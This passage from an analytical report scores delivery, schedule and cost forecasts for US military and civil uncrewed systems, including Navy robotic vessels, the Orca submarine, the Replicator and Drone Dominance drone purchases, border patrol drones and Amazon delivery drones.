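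Of the four companies that lost, Leidos, PacMar and Sea Machines will still get their $15 million. It is less clear whether Birdon will. *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (Ceder, 2026) lists it among the companies that completed the tests, but Naval Today doesn't include it among those receiving the payment.

Two companies sued the Navy after it excluded them before the tests. Blue Water Autonomy asked for a halt to the testing and funding until it could compete again, and Saildrone argued that its long experience operating uncrewed vessels should have qualified it, according to Military Times' *2 defense tech companies sue US Navy after losing out* (2026). In October a court ordered the Navy to reconsider excluding Saildrone but did not require a delay to the tests. A new evaluation could add a competitor without affecting the 30 vessels on order.

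By early December 2026 the Navy had announced no deliveries under these contracts.

### Forecasts still to be scored

The Navy and the press have published several numbers for the new fleet, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Forecast | Made | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 47 medium vessels | May 2026 | End of fiscal 2031 |
| Up to 65 vessels available for lease, for $4.3 billion | First half of 2026 | Fiscal 2031 |
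| Growth from four medium vessels to 30 | Reported June 2026 | 2030 |
| First of the 30 ordered vessels delivered | September 2026 | End of September 2027 |
| Average price of $40 million for those 30 | September 2026 | On completion |

The growth from four vessels to 30 comes from Barrett (2026), *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing*. These figures are fleet sizes, so the 30 presumably include the four vessels the Navy already has. If so, the Navy needs only 26 new ones, and the September orders more than cover that number if they arrive on time.

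At $40 million each, the 47 vessels would cost $1.88 billion, a little less than the $2.1 billion that Congress approved in July 2025 for developing and buying medium vessels. The Navy's initial cost estimate for the program is also just over $2.1 billion. If the 30 vessels on order count toward the 47, the Navy has 17 left to order.

Program officials told GAO that leasing up to 65 vessels was one of several plans. The cost works out to about $66 million per vessel, well above the purchase price. A lease might include crews ashore, maintenance or fuel, but the published figures don't show what the money covers. It is also unclear whether leased vessels would replace some of the 47 or add to them, so the two numbers can't be added to get a fleet of 112.

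The forecast of the first delivery is the easiest to score. The Navy gave itself 12 months, so a vessel that arrives in March 2028 would have a schedule ratio of 1.5. If the vessel takes more than twice as long as forecast, as the Navy's first MQ-25 test aircraft did, it will arrive in late 2028 or later. There is reason to expect a shorter delay this time, because the companies started from existing designs and had vessels at sea before the Navy placed its order.

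Delivery is a weaker milestone than initial operational capability. Officials told GAO that they expect to have approved cybersecurity plans by January 2028, at least three months after the first vessels are due, so a vessel could arrive on time and then wait before the Navy can use it regularly. Anyone scoring this forecast should record the delivery date and the date of the first routine deployment separately.

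The $40 million price looks plausible because the 2020 contract for a single prototype was worth somewhat more than that after inflation. But Saronic's contract has a fixed price, according to Seapower Magazine's *Saronic Awarded Production Contract for Marauder Under U.S. Navy's MUSV Marketplace* (2026), so the builder could lose money even if the cost ratio is near 1, as on the MQ-25. The comparison could also be misleading if the Navy buys the weapons and sensors separately.

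## The Orca robotic submarine

The Navy's Orca submarine was funded, unlike the large surface vessel, but it is still years late. Orca, also called the Extra Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicle, is an autonomous diesel-electric submarine about the size of a subway car. The Navy wants it mainly for laying mines, which is dangerous for sailors. It is too wide to launch from another submarine, so it will sail from a pier.

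In January 2015 the Navy classed new minelaying equipment as an urgent need, and Pentagon guidance generally allows two years to meet such a need. The Navy settled on a large robotic submarine in fiscal 2017, paid Boeing and Lockheed Martin to design rival versions, and chose Boeing in early 2019. GAO's *Extra Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicle* (2022), an audit that Congress asked for, gives the fullest account of what followed.

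### Deliveries against the contract

Boeing's contract called for the first vehicle on December 29, 2020, and another every six months until the fifth on December 29, 2022. This report scores that schedule from February 13, 2019, when the Navy announced the order for the first four. The Navy added the fifth six weeks later, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon's award notice, reprinted in SDQuebec's *Contract Awards by US Department of Defense* (2019), lists only the $43 million the Navy committed that day for the four vehicles, because the Pentagon kept the full contract value secret.

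The Navy received a test vehicle in December 2023 and the first of the five vehicles it had ordered in September 2025. In July 2026, GAO reported that the Navy expected the other four by January 2027.

| Milestone | Contract date | Outcome | Slip | Schedule ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First delivery, counting the test vehicle | December 2020 | December 2023 | 36 months | 2.6 |
| First delivery, not counting the test vehicle | December 2020 | September 2025 | 57 months | 3.6 |
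| All five vehicles | December 2022 | Expected January 2027 | 49 months | 2.1 |

The quantity ratio is zero either way, because Boeing had promised five vehicles by the end of 2022 and had delivered nothing.

The ratio of 3.6 is the fairer score for the first delivery because the test vehicle was not in the 2019 order. The Navy added it in March 2022, for $73 million, to start testing and training while it waited for the vehicles it had ordered. Boeing assembled it using parts of an older company prototype, without the planned battery or the payload module that holds the mines. Press reports don't always distinguish the test vehicle from the ordered ones. Breaking Defense's *After $885 million, GAO warns it's 'unclear' if Navy's major UUV program* (2025) calls the 2023 delivery the first prototype, which would put the delay at three years instead of almost five.

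The test vehicle was late too. Navy officials told GAO in 2022 that it would arrive that October, seven months after they ordered it. It arrived 21 months after the order, a schedule ratio of 3.0.

Even the September 2025 date understates the delay, because the Navy accepted the first prototype before all the contract deliverables were ready. Officials preferred to test it at sea while they waited for the last components, which was probably sensible. In 2025 the program office told GAO that Orca would be ready for operations in fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026. But in July 2026 GAO reported that the Navy still planned sea demonstrations and crew training before fielding the vehicles, and gave no date for fielding them.

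The last row of the table is a forecast. The Navy expects four vehicles in the 16 months after the first, while the original contract allowed 24 months. Boeing could meet the shorter schedule if several are nearly complete.

### Why the vehicles took so long to build

Boeing based Orca on Echo Voyager, a robotic submarine it had built with its own money to demonstrate autonomous technology. Boeing had not designed Echo Voyager to lay mines, and the Navy's requirements forced changes to some of the hardest parts. These changes reduced the advantage that an existing vehicle should have given Boeing in meeting a 22-month schedule.

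The Navy wanted different endurance from Echo Voyager's, so Orca needed a battery with more capacity. The original battery supplier declined to continue into production, and a new one had to develop a fresh design that met the Navy's safety rules. The pressure vessels, which keep batteries and electronics dry inside a hull that floods by design, needed a different material that took longer to obtain and was harder to work with. Boeing also redesigned the payload module for handling mines. It changed other parts because the Navy lifts Orca in and out of the water by crane, while Echo Voyager used an elevator.

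Boeing discovered the full effect of these changes only after it had started building, but it could have found out earlier. Before a weapon enters production, the Navy typically holds a production readiness review, in which officials check that the design is finished and that the contractor and its main suppliers can build it. The Navy wasn't required to hold one for Orca because it classed the vehicles as prototypes in a research effort, even though it planned to use all five on real missions. Officials told GAO that they had looked at Boeing's readiness during the October 2018 design review, but they couldn't produce any record of this.

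The design was still unsettled after its 2018 review. Between that review and GAO's audit, Boeing asked the Navy more than 1,500 times for permission to depart from the specifications. Thirteen requests were major, affecting parts such as the hull, batteries and pressure vessels. By May 2022 the Navy had approved two of these and had not decided the other eleven. Officials said such decisions are slow for a new class of vessel because Navy engineers have no operating data of their own and must rely on the contractor's.

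The Navy had also accepted Boeing's schedule without analyzing it. Officials said the contract promised delivery within two years and set a ceiling price. A ceiling price limits what the Navy pays but does not make the delivery date achievable. The two-year promise matched the time Pentagon guidance allows for urgent needs, so the date may have been a deadline rather than an estimate, like the outside constraints Tate describes.

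A readiness review might not have produced submarines sooner, because the pressure vessels would have been just as hard to build. Its main benefit would have been a later, more realistic date, which the Navy could have used to decide whether it needed every feature. Pentagon guidance on urgent purchases favors an 80 percent solution on time over a 95 percent solution that arrives too late. The Maritime Executive's *GAO: U.S. Navy's Unmanned Systems Programs Needed Restructuring* reports that a later GAO review criticized the Navy for fixing Orca's requirements before developing the technology, which caused delays. The Navy eventually compromised on capability anyway. By January 2025 the intended battery was still in development, and the Navy planned to test with a less capable one.

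Boeing and the Navy also blamed the pandemic. Inside Defense reported that Boeing blamed a combination of the new battery, supply problems and the work of setting up a new industrial base. The pandemic disrupted suppliers, and the Navy paid for some of the search for substitute parts. But the pandemic can't explain the battery supplier's departure or the redesigned payload module.

In 2026, GAO attributed the five years of delay to finding materials for the pressure vessels and building them, while in 2025 it had stressed fabrication and the battery. The two explanations are compatible, because a vehicle with several late parts can't be finished until the last one is ready.

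The program office defends its record by pointing out that Orca is the first autonomous diesel-electric submarine and that the work is moving faster than a traditional development. The first prototype did arrive less than nine years after the effort began, while major programs take an average of 12 years to reach initial operational capability. But prototype delivery is an earlier milestone, so the real gap is smaller. A program can also be faster than average and still miss its own forecast badly.

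### Dependence on Boeing's software

To save time, the Navy reused software that Boeing had written for Echo Voyager. The Navy had no license to the data and couldn't inspect the software, so it relied on Boeing for every change. Program officials now plan to buy more of the data rights.

GAO doesn't list this dependence among the main causes of the five-year delay, but the software wasn't finished when the Navy ordered the vehicles. In January 2024, almost five years after the order, the Navy said autonomy, navigation and battery endurance still needed work. Boeing pays for the software out of its own research budget, so the program office doesn't know what it costs.

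In 2025 officials said it was unclear whether Orca would become a regular program, because they had no clear requirement that Orca could meet within the budget. Under the software deal, the Navy would also have to pay Boeing to modify the code if it changed the payload to suit another mission.

### The forecast revised in 2022

By June 2022 Boeing was more than three years into the work and the first vehicle was 18 months overdue. At that point Boeing tentatively aimed to deliver all five vehicles between February and June 2024. A forecast made that far into a project should be much more accurate than the original, since many of the problems are already known.

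The table scores each forecast for the delivery of all five vehicles, using January 2027 as the outcome and the latest date in any range. The June 2023 and March 2024 forecasts appear in the Congressional Research Service's report. The report dates the first forecast by its publication, so that forecast may be slightly older.

| Forecast made | All five due by | Months allowed | Months on the latest date | Schedule ratio |
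|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | December 2022 | 46 | 95 | 2.1 |
| June 2022 | June 2024 | 24 | 55 | 2.3 |
| June 2023 | August 2024 | 14 | 43 | 3.1 |
| March 2024 | December 2025 | 21 | 34 | 1.6 |
| January 2025 | December 2025 | 11 | 24 | 2.2 |

The 2022 forecast was proportionally no better than the original contract's. The first vehicle provides a check that doesn't rely on the January 2027 date. Under the 2022 forecast, it was due in at most 24 months, but it took 39, a schedule ratio of at least 1.6.

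In 2022 the Navy again accepted Boeing's date without checking it, although more information was available than in 2019. It had not yet received the new battery for testing, and most of the major design departures were awaiting a decision. Nobody had analyzed the risks in the new schedule, and officials told GAO that they did not plan to give up features to save time. GAO correctly concluded that more delays were likely.

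The pandemic is an even weaker excuse for this forecast, because it had been going on for two years when Boeing set the 2024 dates. In March 2024 Boeing executives said the production line had recovered and they would deliver everything before the end of 2025. The expected finish has since slipped another 13 months.

### What the Navy paid

In 2016 the Navy estimated that the five vehicles would cost $379 million. By its fiscal 2023 budget request, the planned cost was $621 million, an increase of $242 million, or 64 percent. These figures are in then-year dollars, so part of the rise is inflation.

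The test vehicle accounts for $73 million of the increase. Without it, the ratio falls to 1.45. Navy officials attributed another $55 million to running the program office for longer than planned, $50 million to fabrication, $43 million to design, and $21 million to a test site missing from the original estimate. The 2016 estimate had no breakdown, so GAO couldn't check these explanations against it.

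Boeing's contract has a ceiling price, so fabrication makes up only about a fifth of the growth, and the ratio leaves out Boeing's losses, as it does for the MQ-25. The ceiling for all five vehicles was $281.5 million in 2022, or about $56 million each, and by June 2023 the program reported that Boeing had reached it.

The planned price of the next Orcas gives a rough idea of what the vehicle costs to build. In its fiscal 2025 budget, the Navy planned to buy one a year from fiscal 2026, starting at $113.3 million. That is twice the ceiling price per prototype, and inflation alone would not explain the increase, though the two prices may not cover the same equipment.

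Breaking Defense put total spending at about $885 million by June 2025. That would be 2.3 times the 2016 estimate, but Breaking Defense doesn't say which year's dollars it used. GAO's 2025 assessment reports costs in fiscal 2025 dollars, so the two figures probably aren't comparable.

### What the Navy agreed to change

GAO made two recommendations in 2022, and the Navy accepted both. It agreed to hold production readiness reviews before buying any vehicles beyond the five prototypes and the test vehicle, and to produce fuller cost and schedule estimates so that it could tell whether Boeing's dates for the prototypes were achievable.

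As of August 2025, GAO listed both recommendations as open. The Navy had updated its cost estimates with actual data and planned to complete a full cost estimate and the first readiness reviews in fiscal 2026. That was too late to test the prototype schedule, because the first prototype arrived just before that fiscal year began. The full estimate can still help with any later purchases.

The Navy may buy a different vehicle instead of Orca. In July 2024 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a competitive demonstration of very large robotic submarines because commercial alternatives had appeared. The Navy has since set up a separate project, the Combat Autonomous Maritime Platform, to assess and buy commercially available undersea vehicles. As of January 2026 the Navy was still working out the requirements.

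## Replicator and the Pentagon's mass drone purchases

The Navy ordered just five of its large Orca submarines, but in August 2023 the Pentagon promised small drones in large numbers. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced a plan called Replicator to "field attritable autonomous systems at scale of multiple thousands, in multiple domains" within 18 to 24 months (quoted to a House subcommittee in Greenwalt, 2023, *DOD’s Replicator Program*). "Attritable" systems are cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them in combat, and the domains include air, land and sea. Hicks wanted to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. Planners drew on the war in Ukraine, where by outside estimates Ukrainian forces were using up to 10,000 cheap drones a month.

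### The plan to save time

To field systems in two years instead of the average 12, the Pentagon had to overlap or skip most of its usual steps. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, ran the effort. According to its *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023), the effort would begin with systems the armed services already had under way. Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight any war with China, would help identify the missions. Officials would nominate existing drones suited to those missions, and the team would pick which ones to speed up. Solicitations open to newer companies would follow. Hicks co-chaired the steering group with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so these small purchases got unusually senior attention.

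Former officials described more of the method at an August 2025 event, recorded in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). Aditi Kumar, the unit's former principal deputy director, said that teams did their usual work in parallel instead of in sequence. The services still led most of the purchases. Congress also let the office move money from research to production without the separate approval normally required.

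Replicator's funding came to about $1 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists $300 million that the Pentagon asked to transfer from other programs, $200 million that Congress appropriated for fiscal 2024, and a $500 million request for fiscal 2025. Kumar said the planners thought they could find enough money in existing programs that wouldn't spend it in time. The Pentagon didn't give the total value of the contracts when The Washington Times (2025) asked for it, so this report has no cost ratio for Replicator.

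Greenwalt, a military analyst, told the subcommittee in October 2023 that the Pentagon's purchasing system could meet such a timetable only in very limited circumstances, outside the normal budgeting rules. A year into the program, Hicks said in remarks published by Air University that it was on track to field multiple thousands of drones by the end of August 2025.

### One former official's count

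The Pentagon published no total at the deadline, and DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* reports that it would not give a current number. The best-known figure comes from T.S. Allen, who directed Replicator's first phase until early that summer. At the Brookings event, a week before the two-year deadline, Allen said the team had delivered hundreds of drones to troops and put thousands more on contract.

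The target was secret too. Some executives at companies with Replicator contracts told The Washington Times that they had never learned it. The table therefore estimates the quantity ratio from the words "multiple thousands" and "hundreds", using a low and a high reading of each.

| Promised | 200 delivered | 900 delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

The range of 0.04 to 0.45 is wide, but all of it is below half. The lower end is less certain than the upper end because the secret target could have been more than 5,000, while "multiple thousands" can hardly mean fewer than 2,000.

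The figure of "hundreds" has less support than the number of articles repeating it suggests. The Congressional Research Service attributes it to one former defense official and links to the Brookings event. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* and The Washington Times both take the number from the Research Service, although the Times interviewed a dozen people. DefenseScoop refers to several current and former officials but names only Allen as giving a quantity.

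Allen's count also stopped when he left, so more drones may have arrived in July and August. But the Pentagon would have had to field more than 1,000 in about two months to reach even 2,000, and officials reported no such surge when journalists asked.

### On contract, delivered and fielded

Allen called the result "mission accomplished" and critics called it a failure. They largely agree on the facts but disagree about which stage of a purchase counts as success.

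| Stage | What has happened | Replicator in mid-2025 | Quantity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| On contract | The Pentagon has signed for the systems | Thousands | Possibly 1 or more |
| Delivered | The supplier has handed them over | Hundreds | Below 0.5 |
| Fielded | A unit has them and can use them | Hundreds at most | Below 0.5 |

Hicks had promised to "field" the systems, so the last row is the fair measure of the result. By the time the deadline arrived, the wording had become looser. Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, describes the goal as to "procure" multiple thousands, which signed contracts could satisfy.

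Contracts are a weak substitute because they can commit the buyer to very little. In September 2026 the Army and a Pentagon task force announced ten awards for counter-drone equipment, worth billions of dollars. *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that officials had legally committed only $50 million, less than 1 percent of the total, and that the rest depended on Congress funding it in the new fiscal year. Replicator's contracts may have been much firmer, since Allen said the drones were still coming off the assembly line. But drones still in production would have been no use to a commander who had planned to have them by August 2025.

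The former officials argue more convincingly that the number was never the only goal. Doug Beck, who then led the Defense Innovation Unit, said in November 2023, before the target was missed, that Replicator was "first and foremost about transforming internal processes." Kumar said the concrete target was useful because it forced people to solve particular problems, such as the lack of a cybersecurity process for small suppliers. Allen described an Army brigade commander who took command with no modern drones and a year later counted Replicator's drones among the brigade's most lethal weapons. Allen also said ground forces probably needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered.

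These gains may be real, but nobody set a standard in 2023 for how much the Pentagon's procedures had to change, so nobody can say whether they changed enough. The Navy's claim to have learned from its robotic ship prototypes has the same problem. The delivery target did have a number and a date, and Allen said the team was serious about delivering thousands of drones.

### Why so few arrived in time

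Software caused more trouble than the planners expected. Kumar said that everyone went to work on hardware after Hicks's announcement, but the real challenge turned out to be software that lets one commander direct many different machines. Allen's team spent about six months just gathering the military's scattered data into a few places where developers could use it. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, the Pentagon struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones. Asia Times's summary of the same reporting adds failed rudders on robotic boats and systems that misidentified objects. Defenders and critics both point to software problems, which makes software the best supported of the causes.

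The choice of systems also slowed delivery. The Journal found that some were unfinished, or existed only as a concept, when officials selected them. Kumar accepts part of this. The team deliberately mixed designs that were ready to scale with bets on new firms, knowing that some of them might not reach hundreds or thousands of units in two years. That may have been a sensible way to build an industry, but it made the two-year delivery promise harder to keep.

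Production capacity mattered for individual suppliers. Kumar recalled that makers of the Switchblade, a drone that circles and then dives into its target, had been building it in single-digit quantities before Replicator. He thought Replicator's quantities were too small to strain the wider supply chain. Responsible Statecraft puts the larger Switchblade 600 at well over $100,000 each. At that price, Replicator's whole $1 billion would have bought fewer than 10,000, with nothing left for boats or software.

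Some of The Washington Times's sources blamed politics. One former official said that the Trump administration gave the program very low priority after taking office in January 2025. Another said that the services bought fewer drones during the transition and the innovation unit had to make up the difference. But Hegseth, the new defense secretary, testified to Congress in June 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides" toward fielding multiple thousands. The change of government may have hurt deliveries in the last months, but it explains little of the failure to meet the earlier end of Hicks's range, February 2025, which was only weeks after the transition.

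### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator out of the innovation unit and into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new organization within Special Operations Command. Some insiders told The Washington Times that the move could limit the program's benefits to one part of the military, though it was meant to show all the services how to buy quickly. Others said that special forces have long been good at developing new equipment, and that the innovation unit had always planned to hand the program over. Replicator's second phase, which covered defenses against small drones, went to Joint Interagency Task Force 401.

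Asia Times reports that the new group had less than two years to field effective systems, which puts its deadline around the second half of 2027. If the group meets that deadline and its systems count toward Hicks's promise, fulfilling that promise will have taken about four years instead of two, a schedule ratio of about 2.0.

In November 2026, the Pentagon said that a new office for uncrewed systems had delivered more than 25,000 systems that year to Central Command, which covers the Middle East. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), more than 24,000 of them were defenses against drones. Just over 1,300 were attack drones, and a little over 100 were robotic boats and submarines. Even if all of these roughly 1,400 vehicles belonged to Replicator, they would fall short of the promised "multiple thousands",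 so the announcement does not show that the program succeeded late.

### Drone Dominance

The Pentagon published numbers for its next mass drone purchase. In July 2025 Hegseth directed the military to give every squad small attack drones by the end of fiscal 2026, and in December the department, by then also calling itself the War Department, asked companies whether they could build them. According to *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (Lopez, 2025), the Drone Dominance program would spend $1 billion on about 340,000 drones over two years. It would buy them in four phases, each starting with a competition called a Gauntlet, in which military operators fly and score the companies' drones. In the first phase, from February to July 2026, 12 companies would build 30,000 drones at $5,000 each. By the last phase, the order would rise to 150,000 drones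 and the price would fall to $2,300 each.

Most of these are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target using video from the drone's camera. They are uncrewed but mostly not autonomous, so the forecast is mainly about manufacturing. The program publishes a running count of orders and deliveries, so its forecast is much easier to check than Replicator's.

On March 5, 2026, just after the first Gauntlet, Pentagon official Travis Metz gave the clearest delivery date. He said the winners would receive orders for 30,000 drones and military units would get them over the next five months (DefenseScoop, 2026), which meant by early August.

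By June the program had ordered 20,000 drones, according to Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026). Neros, the fastest supplier, had shipped all 2,400 of its drones, and the military had accepted 1,040 of them. The other companies together had shipped 560. The War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026), from the same month, however, quotes Metz as saying "we have ordered 30,000."

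Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) gives the program's count for August 25, about three weeks after Metz's date.

| Stage on August 25, 2026 | Drones | Ratio to the 30,000 promised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 22,320 | 0.74 |
| Delivered | 13,440 | 0.45 |
| Accepted | 11,440 at most | 0.38 at most |

The military inspects delivered drones before accepting them. By August 25, it had accepted none of the 2,000 drones from Ukrainian Defense Drones Corp, so the last row can't exceed 11,440. The true figure was lower because deliveries from two more companies were also awaiting acceptance. Inside Unmanned Systems notes that the cause of the delay could be faulty parts or paperwork that the manufacturers don't control.

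The best estimate of the first phase's quantity ratio is therefore 0.45 for deliveries, and slightly less on the due date itself. That is about as good as the most generous reading of Replicator and much better than the zeros for Orca and the Navy's large surface vessel. The schedule ratio was at least 1.13 on August 25. Suppliers were speeding up and had delivered more than 10,000 drones since June. At that pace they would have delivered all 22,320 by about the end of October, for a schedule ratio of around 1.5, although one company, Perennial Autonomy, had delivered none of its order.

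Part of the shortfall from 30,000 drones arose because the program had ordered only 22,320. Inside Unmanned Systems attributes most of the remaining delay to a shortage of parts. American law bars the military from using the cheap Chinese components that Russian and Ukrainian factories rely on, and few other suppliers make enough motors, batteries, sensors and flight electronics. Program officials knew this and wanted the orders to attract new suppliers. That is a reasonable industrial policy, but their five-month deadline depended on factories that were still short of parts.

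Hegseth's goal of a drone for every squad is harder to judge, because the delivery count doesn't show which units received the drones or had people trained to fly them. He also promised tens of thousands of small drones in 2026. To meet that forecast, the military needs at least 20,000 by December 31, which is 6,560 more than it had in late August.

### Prices and the larger target

The program's forecasts for the full two years changed within months.

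| Source | Date | Total | Due | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez | December 2025 | About 340,000 | Over two years | $2,300 |
| West (2026) | February 2026 | Over 200,000 | January 2028 | Not given |
| War Department | June 2026 | Over 200,000 | 2027 | About $3,000 |

The planned total fell by up to 41 percent and the price target rose by about 30 percent before the program had finished its first phase. The official budget rose only slightly, from $1 billion in December to $1.1 billion in June. Any assessment in 2028 that compares the program with the 200,000 figure will be using a revised baseline.

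A cost ratio can't be calculated yet because the $5,000 and $3,000 figures are targets, and the program counts drones, not what the military paid for them. In September 2026, officials described the second Gauntlet's drones as cheaper than the first's but gave no price, according to Harper (2026), *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*.

Quality did improve. All 11 designs that flew the long-distance test in the second Gauntlet reached 15 kilometers, while only 24 percent of drones in the first reached 10. The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners, twice the first phase's target. Perennial Autonomy came first in the long-range category, a few weeks after the program's count showed no first-phase deliveries from the company. Inside Unmanned Systems notes that Perennial has supplied many other drones directly to military units,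 and that it had taken over its first-phase place from Napatree.

The remaining schedule leaves little time to deliver the last and largest orders. Harper reports that the third Gauntlet should start about six months after the second, and the fourth about six months after the third ends, which puts the fourth around September 2027. Even if every company delivered within the four and a half months allowed by the first phase's contracts, the last drones would arrive in early 2028.

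Whether the program meets its target may therefore depend again on whether the target is to buy the drones or to field them. West told senators that the department intended to "purchase" more than 200,000 drones by January 2028, and orders placed after the fourth Gauntlet could satisfy that. The War Department announced in June that it intends to "field" them by 2027, which would require suppliers to deliver the final phase much faster than they delivered the first.

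## Civil drones: border patrol, delivery and official forecasts

The Pentagon's forecasts mostly cover the time until a unit has its drones. US Customs and Border Protection also forecast how many hours it would fly its own drones, and it flew about a fifth of them.

### Border patrol drones

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) tested drones on the southwest border in fiscal 2004 and then bought Predator Bs, large remotely piloted aircraft that can stay up for 20 hours and watch the ground with cameras and radar. By fiscal 2013 it had committed about $360 million and had a fleet of ten. Its operating plan called for four 16-hour patrols every day of that year, or 23,296 hours. The drones flew 5,102 hours, according to *U.S. Customs and Border Protection's Unmanned Aircraft System Program* (2014), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department.

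The quantity ratio is 0.22, using flight hours instead of deliveries. The agency had enough drones, but each flew an average of 1.4 hours a day when the plan needed about 6.4. The agency said a tight budget had left it short of crews, spare parts and ground facilities. Airspace restrictions and weather grounded other flights. The agency doesn't fly the drones in thunderstorms, high winds or cloud, so the auditors called its longer-term goal of flying around the clock unattainable. The auditors had reported the same shortage of flight hours in May 2012.

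The agency said it met other goals in its plan, some of them early, including flights over coastal and international waters. Those goals concerned what the drones could do, but the agency misjudged how often it could afford to use them.

### The cost of a flight hour

For fiscal 2013, the agency calculated a cost of $2,468 per flight hour, and the auditors calculated $12,255. The table compares the two calculations in rounded millions of dollars.

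| Cost | Agency | Auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and support | 9.5 | 24.5 |
| Pilots and other personnel | 0 | 17.1 |
| Depreciation of aircraft and equipment | 0 | 7.7 |
| Operational support | 0 | 5.5 |
| Satellite links | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Base overhead | 0 | 2.1 |
| Radar that detects people and vehicles | 0 | 1.7 |
| Fuel | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Engineering services | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 12.0 | 62.5 |

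Personnel was the largest cost that the agency left out entirely. But almost a third of the gap comes from maintenance and support, which both the agency and the auditors counted. The agency objected that the auditors had used the value of its contracts instead of what it had paid. By November 2014 it had paid 92 percent of the value of the three main contracts, so using payments would lower the auditors' figure only to about $11,750 an hour. It had paid $23.1 million for maintenance and support, more than twice the amount in its own calculation.

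The agency also defended its method as standard practice, similar to the Pentagon's, and useful for following trends. The agency left out pilots' pay and the radar because other budgets covered them. This narrow figure makes sense for deciding whether to fly one more hour, since the agency has already bought the aircraft and hired the pilots, but not for choosing between drones, crewed aircraft and ground sensors. White House budget rules require agencies to track the full cost of their aircraft, though the agency argued it was unclear how those rules applied to drones.

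The $2,468 figure was for a past year, so the fivefold gap isn't a ratio of actual to forecast cost. The agency did forecast that drones would make border surveillance 25 to 50 percent cheaper per mile, but nobody can check that forecast because the agency never tracked the cost per mile.

The missed flight hours also raised the hourly cost. If the same $62.5 million had paid for all 23,296 planned hours, each would have cost about $2,700. The real figure would have been higher, since more flying would have needed more crews, parts and fuel. A program can buy its aircraft at the forecast price and still have a much higher hourly cost than planned if it flies them too little. This effect can't be seen in the military cases because few of those systems have been in regular use.

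### The dispute over results

The agency had expected the drones to lead to more arrests. In fiscal 2013 it credited them with 2,161 of the 120,939 apprehensions in the Tucson sector in Arizona and 111 of the 154,453 in the Rio Grande Valley in Texas. The agency replied that detections were a better measure, because agents on the ground make the arrests, and that its radar had detected 18,239 people in Arizona. That is reasonable, but after eight years the program had no performance measures.

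Inspector General John Roth said in a press release, quoted by the aviation news outlet AIN (2015), that he saw no evidence that the drones made the border more secure. In the audit itself, his office accepted that they contributed to border security but objected that the agency couldn't prove how much.

At the time of the audit, the agency's long-term plan was to add 14 aircraft for about $443 million. The agency replied to the auditors that it would fly its existing fleet more before adding to it, and planned to buy only a replacement for an aircraft that had crashed in January 2014. The auditors were skeptical, partly because the agency had given them a similar assurance in April 2012, two months after drafting the expansion plan. The agency promised new performance measures by March 2015 but kept its method of calculating the hourly cost. Magnuson reported in *DHS budget request has little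 for maligned border drone program* that the department's next budget request had little money for the drones.

### Amazon's delivery drones

Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, unveiled a delivery drone on the television program *60 Minutes* in December 2013. Accounts of his forecast differ, which affects how to score it. Fortune (2026) reports that he predicted deliveries could arrive within four to five years. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon finally set to deliver on its 13-year-old drone promise*, writes that Bezos estimated they were "at least four or five years away."

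Amazon launched its drone delivery service in 2022, according to Wikipedia's *Amazon Prime Air*. It therefore took eight to nine years, which is 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as forecast if Bezos meant four to five years. If he said "at least", the date was the earliest possible one and Amazon didn't miss it, although readers took it as a target.

The launch is also a poor guide to how many parcels the drones carried. Wikipedia puts the total at roughly 16,000 deliveries by February 2026, an average of at most about 14 a day since the launch. In August 2026, Amazon said it was making thousands of deliveries a day and had made "hundreds of thousands" since January, according to Chain Drug Review. Both figures can be right only if volume grew more than a hundredfold within months. The Wikipedia total may be out of date, but either way most of the growth came more than 12 years after the forecast.

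Amazon now has several forecasts to score:

| Forecast | Due |
|---|---|
| Service in nearly 500 cities and towns | End of 2026 |
| 30 million customers within reach | End of 2026 |
| 500 million packages a year | End of the decade |

In August 2026 Prime Air had 11 sites in 10 metropolitan areas, according to Fox Business' *Amazon plans massive expansion of Prime Air drone deliveries*, and Amazon described its plan to serve 500 places as a sixfold expansion. If the number of towns per site stays the same, Amazon will need about 66 sites. Each site covers about 175 square miles, according to Tolomia's *Amazon Plans Drone Delivery Expansion to 500 U.S. Cities by 2026*. Reaching 30 million customers from 66 sites would require about 2,600 customers per square mile, an ordinary suburban density, so the year-end targets of 500 places and 30 million customers are consistent with each other. To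 meet them, Amazon would have to open about 55 sites in little more than four months.

The volume target of 500 million packages a year, reported in Postal Times' *Amazon to scale up drone delivery in 2026, CEO says*, is far more demanding. It works out to about 1.4 million packages a day, more than a hundred times the current rate. Amazon plans to launch drones from its same-day warehouses, of which it has more than 85. Split across 85 sites, the target would require each to send out about 11 drones a minute, day and night. Amazon can build more sites, but opening one doesn't create the demand to keep it that busy. As with the border drones, the forecast of use is much harder to meet than the forecast of availability.

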